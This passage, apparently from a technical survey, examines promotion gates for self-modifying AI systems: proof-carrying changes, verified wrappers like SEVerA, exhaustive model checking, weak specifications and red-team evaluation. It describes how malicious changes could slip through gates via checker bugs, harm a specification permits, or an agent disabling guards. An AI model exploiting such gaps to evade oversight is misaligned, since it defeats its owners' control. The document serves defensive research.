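A time limit restores the guarantee, but for a weaker score. If the score counts only what a program does within T steps, the gate can run every candidate for T steps and compare the results. The troublesome candidate no longer works, because it would run out of time running the whole gate inside itself. But the gate doesn't test what a program does after step T. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which this gap lets harmful updates through without any attacker. With 20 tasks, the first agent solves all of them, but too slowly to count. Each update makes the agent fast on one task and unable to do another. After ten updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the agent can solve without the time limit has fallen from 20 to 10. An owner can detect the loss by occasionally testing with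 a longer limit.

### Changes that carry a proof

The theorem rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete. A gate can still be sound if it rejects every change it can't verify, but it will then reject some good changes.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, is a practical way to build such a gate. The supplier of a program sends a certificate with it, and the recipient runs a checker that uses the certificate to confirm that the program obeys a safety policy (*Certificate size reduction in Abstraction-Carrying Code*, 2010). Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which can be very hard. The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier, because the checker works independently (*A formally verified compiler back-end*, 2009).

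For a promotion gate, let S be a property such as "this change never sends data outside the system". The checker is sound if

for every change x and every certificate c, if the checker accepts (x, c), then x has property S.

This statement covers certificates written by an attacker as well as honest ones. For attack goals that require breaking S, the worst-case promotion rate is therefore zero at every attack budget that leaves the checker intact. This holds even if the attacker is more capable than any red team, knows the gate's code and submits a million changes. None of the confidence bounds for tests with no promotions supports a claim of this kind.

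A gate that requires a certificate for every change also rejects some real improvements. Moser and colleagues discuss the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. A computer could list everything such a gate would accept by trying every possible certificate in turn, but it could not list all the real improvements under the score J, because showing that J(p) = 0 may require showing that p never stops. The gate therefore misses infinitely many real improvements. In practice the loss may be small or large, so the owner has to measure it on harmless changes, as with any other gate. In Philipp's work, the checkers for one type of solver accepted 15,662 proofs from 15,693 runs, a failure rate of 0.2%. But he had developed the proof format on the same benchmark problems, so the failure rate could be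 higher on unfamiliar ones.

Some properties are simple enough for the gate to check without a certificate. For example, Ganesan's Infinity Machine limits which files an edit may change, and how many. If the code for this check is correct, no edit that breaks the limits can pass, whoever wrote it. An owner can also restrict what a proposal can express. In one mode, Soni's system Antahkarana may propose changes only to its policy, in a format that cannot refer to the gate. A program then determines whether a change makes the policy stricter or looser, and a person must approve any change that loosens it.

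A change to a model's weights is harder to cover, because nobody can prove much about what a large neural network will output. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead proves properties of the program around the model. In this system, an AI planner writes agents as programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each call to a model comes with a contract that its output must satisfy. A wrapper samples outputs from the model until one satisfies the contract, and if none does, it uses a fallback that the verifier has already approved. The verifier then proves that the whole program meets the user's specification for any output the contract allows, so the proof holds for all possible weights, including those produced by later training.

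Banerjee and colleagues report no violations of the specification on any of their four kinds of task, and better performance than the agents they compared with. In earlier work on one of these tasks, customer service, unconstrained agents broke company policy in 68% to 76% of conversations. But the guarantee depends on checkers that the user supplies and has to trust, and it covers only what the specification requires. Banerjee and colleagues note that many programs satisfy the specification and are nearly useless.

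### What a proof still takes on trust

A proof checker is itself a program, and it relies on other programs to read its input and report its result. CertiBlock, described in *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026), rewrites programs in block-based languages such as Scratch to make them more efficient. No bug in the 5,352 lines of its optimiser and test tools can make the checker accept an unsound rewrite, but users have to trust all 9,921 lines of the checker.

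The parts of a system that are supposed to provide certainty can contain errors. Philipp found that three existing proof checkers accepted proofs of false claims. One of them misread a number in its input, so it checked a proof about a different formula. He also lists three known bugs in Verus, the program verifier he used, each of which lets it accept a false statement. In his own system, the definitions behind one component failed four of six independent reviews, although the component had reported complete success every time. An attacker who found one of these errors first could have used it to get a malicious change accepted.

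Philipp therefore attaches to every result a "trust manifest", which lists the components that the proof relies on but doesn't cover. A "certified" result holds for the input as the trusted parser reads it, relative to the approved specification, and assuming everything in the manifest works. Nothing can be concluded from a "not certified" result. A red team can use the manifest to decide what to attack, though the manifest doesn't reduce the risk by itself.

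The proposer must also be unable to change the trusted parts. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that may rewrite their own tools and working methods but cannot change the proof checker or the scoring. Philipp's guards do not yet have this separation. They run under the same user account as the agents, so he can't rule out that an agent will deliberately disable them.

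### Checking every case in a small model

If a gate's decision depends on a few facts that each have only a few possible values, a program can check every combination. This is exhaustive model checking. Soni applies it to the gate that decides whether Antahkarana may adopt an improvement to its own abilities. Five rules must hold for every input to a model of the gate:

- The gate accepts only a strict, verified gain that has passed a red-team test.
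- The improver can't edit the acceptance criteria.
- The owner can reverse every accepted change in one step.
- The gate never accepts a change on the strength of an out-of-date test suite alone.
- The decision uses externally verified correctness, never the model's own stated confidence.

The model has 72 reachable inputs, and the rules hold for all of them, so the failure rate in the model is exactly zero. If the 72 had been a random sample from a larger set, the same result would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was at most 4.1%.

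A checker with a bug could report success whatever the model did. To guard against this, Soni wrote a deliberately broken version of the model for each rule. The checker caught all five and gave a counterexample for each. Like positive controls for a red team, the broken models show that the checker can detect at least one violation of each rule, but not that it would detect every violation.

The result is about the model, and Soni states that it doesn't cover the learned components or all of the code. The model treats its inputs, such as whether a gain is real, as correct. If the benchmark is wrong or the red team is weak, the gate can follow all five rules and still accept a harmful change. The program that runs may also differ from the model. Soni checks for such differences in another part of Antahkarana, the logic that decides whether an action may take effect, by replaying records of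 the system's behavior through the model. A mismatch blocks the release. One million artificial but legal records passed, and a hand-made illegal one failed. This check makes a difference between the model and the code less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Evidence about the running gate still comes from ordinary trials. In one run with a real language model, the gate rejected a candidate that only raised the model's confidence and another that lowered its accuracy. Two rejections provide very little evidence of how often the gate accepts bad changes. Soni also built the system, chose the rules and wrote the broken models himself. Outsiders can rerun his published checks, but they would also need to judge whether these five rules are the right ones.

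### Harm that the specification permits

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but it can't show that the specification rules out everything its owner would object to. *claimcheck* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing specifications with what people asked for, gives the example of a specification that requires a program's output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

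The same thing can happen in serious systems. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) describe IronFleet, a formally verified distributed system. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the original code did. Other researchers removed that protection with a small patch, and the faulty version still passed verification.

Silva and colleagues measured how often specifications allow more than one output for the same permitted input. They call these specifications weak, and call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input. To show that a specification is weak, their tool makes small changes to a program, keeps the versions that still pass verification, and looks for an input on which one of them gives a different answer from the original. In one case the program calculates how many rungs to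 add to a ladder, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always answers 0 also passes verification, even though the correct answer for one ladder is 462.

Of 3,910 specifications from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) were weak. This overstates the problem, because an AI model was asked to write one strong and one weak specification for each task in the larger benchmark. In the smaller benchmark, 51 of 218 (23%) were weak. The mislabelled cases are more worrying. In the larger benchmark's single-program files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. People labelled the smaller benchmark, and 19 of their 20 errors were weak specifications they had labelled strong.

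A weak specification isn't always dangerous, since the freedom it leaves may be harmless, and a strong one can still be wrong. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an earlier paper by Philipp, an AI agent wrote part of an encryption program using a rule that was correct only for the smallest of several key settings. Every proof succeeded because the specification contained the same mistake. Tests with known correct answers for the larger settings exposed it. AI models also make such mistakes when they write only the specification. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to specify that two numbers share no common factor, but it required only that at least one be odd, which allows 3 and 6.

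Philipp argues that an attacker could exploit this gap. The specification for one of his checkers requires everything the checker accepts to be correct, but leaves much of its other behaviour open. A harmful change confined to that open behaviour would pass every mechanical check in his system, with valid proofs and the gate working as designed. He reached this conclusion by comparing the theorem with what each check examines, without building such a change. He sees human review of the specification as the only remedy.

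The same is true of exhaustive model checking, which can't detect violations of a rule that nobody wrote. An owner can extend the specification, for example by also requiring the checker to accept every valid proof, and each addition rules out some attacks. But no one can show that a list of properties covers every harm, because "harm" has no complete formal definition to compare the list with.

### Dividing the work between proof and red team

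An owner should use proof, direct checks or enumeration for every important property that can be stated exactly, such as which files a change may alter or who may approve a looser policy. Red-teaming is needed for the rest, which consists of the trusted parts, the specification, and the procedures that ensure the checks run. A red team should probably start with the tools that enforce the process, because they let most of Philipp's seeded defects through, while the verified checkers stopped all of them.

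A large share of the effort should go to the trusted parts, because a failure in any one of them can invalidate the whole proof. The worst-case promotion rate for a covered goal is zero if the manifest is right, but it could be 100% if the attacker can make a trusted parser misread a change. The proof doesn't give the probability of such a failure, so an evaluator has no basis for turning "proved, given these assumptions" into a figure such as 0.1%.

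A red team can attack a specification without building anything, by reading it and describing a harm that the wording allows, as Philipp did. The owner then decides whether to add a rule. An automatic search like the one by Silva and colleagues can help, although theirs found evidence for only 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications. If the owner can't write a suitable rule, the red team should build malicious proposals that satisfy every existing rule and measure how often the rest of the gate accepts them.

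The evaluator should exclude goals that a proof already covers when calculating that rate. Suppose that 24 of the 60 goals in the invented test require changing a protected file, that a sound check makes this impossible, and that the red team achieves none of the 60. Counting all 60 goals gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the red team's success rate per goal, while counting only the 36 that were open to attack gives 8.0%. The second figure is the relevant one because a real attacker who knew about the check would choose from those 36.

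The next table lists suggested wordings for several kinds of evidence. R stands for the red team, B for its budget and S for the proved property.

| Evidence | What the evaluator can claim |
|---|---|
| A red-team test with no promotions | "R achieved none of 60 goals within B, so its success rate per goal is below 4.9% with 95% confidence. We have no upper bound for a better attacker." |
| A sound checker for S | "The gate accepts no change that breaks S, whoever submits it and however often they try, provided that the parts in the trust manifest work correctly. We make no claim about harm that S permits." |
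| Exhaustive checking of a model | "None of the model's 72 inputs breaks any of the five rules, and the checker caught all five broken models. We have not proved that the running gate matches the model." |
| A sound checker, and a red team that attacked the trusted parts | The claim for the checker, followed by: "R ran 20 independent campaigns against the trusted parts within B. None succeeded, so its success rate per campaign is below 13.9% with 95% confidence." |
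| A sound checker, and a red team that pursued harm S permits | The claim for the checker, followed by: "R achieved none of 36 goals that S leaves open, so its success rate on such goals is below 8.0% with 95% confidence." |

Only the claims about the checker and the model cover every attack, and each holds for a stated property under stated assumptions. The percentages all describe R, even when reported alongside a proof. An evaluator with both kinds of evidence should keep them in separate sentences, because a reader could easily take "verified, with a promotion rate below 8%" to mean that the 8% is proven.
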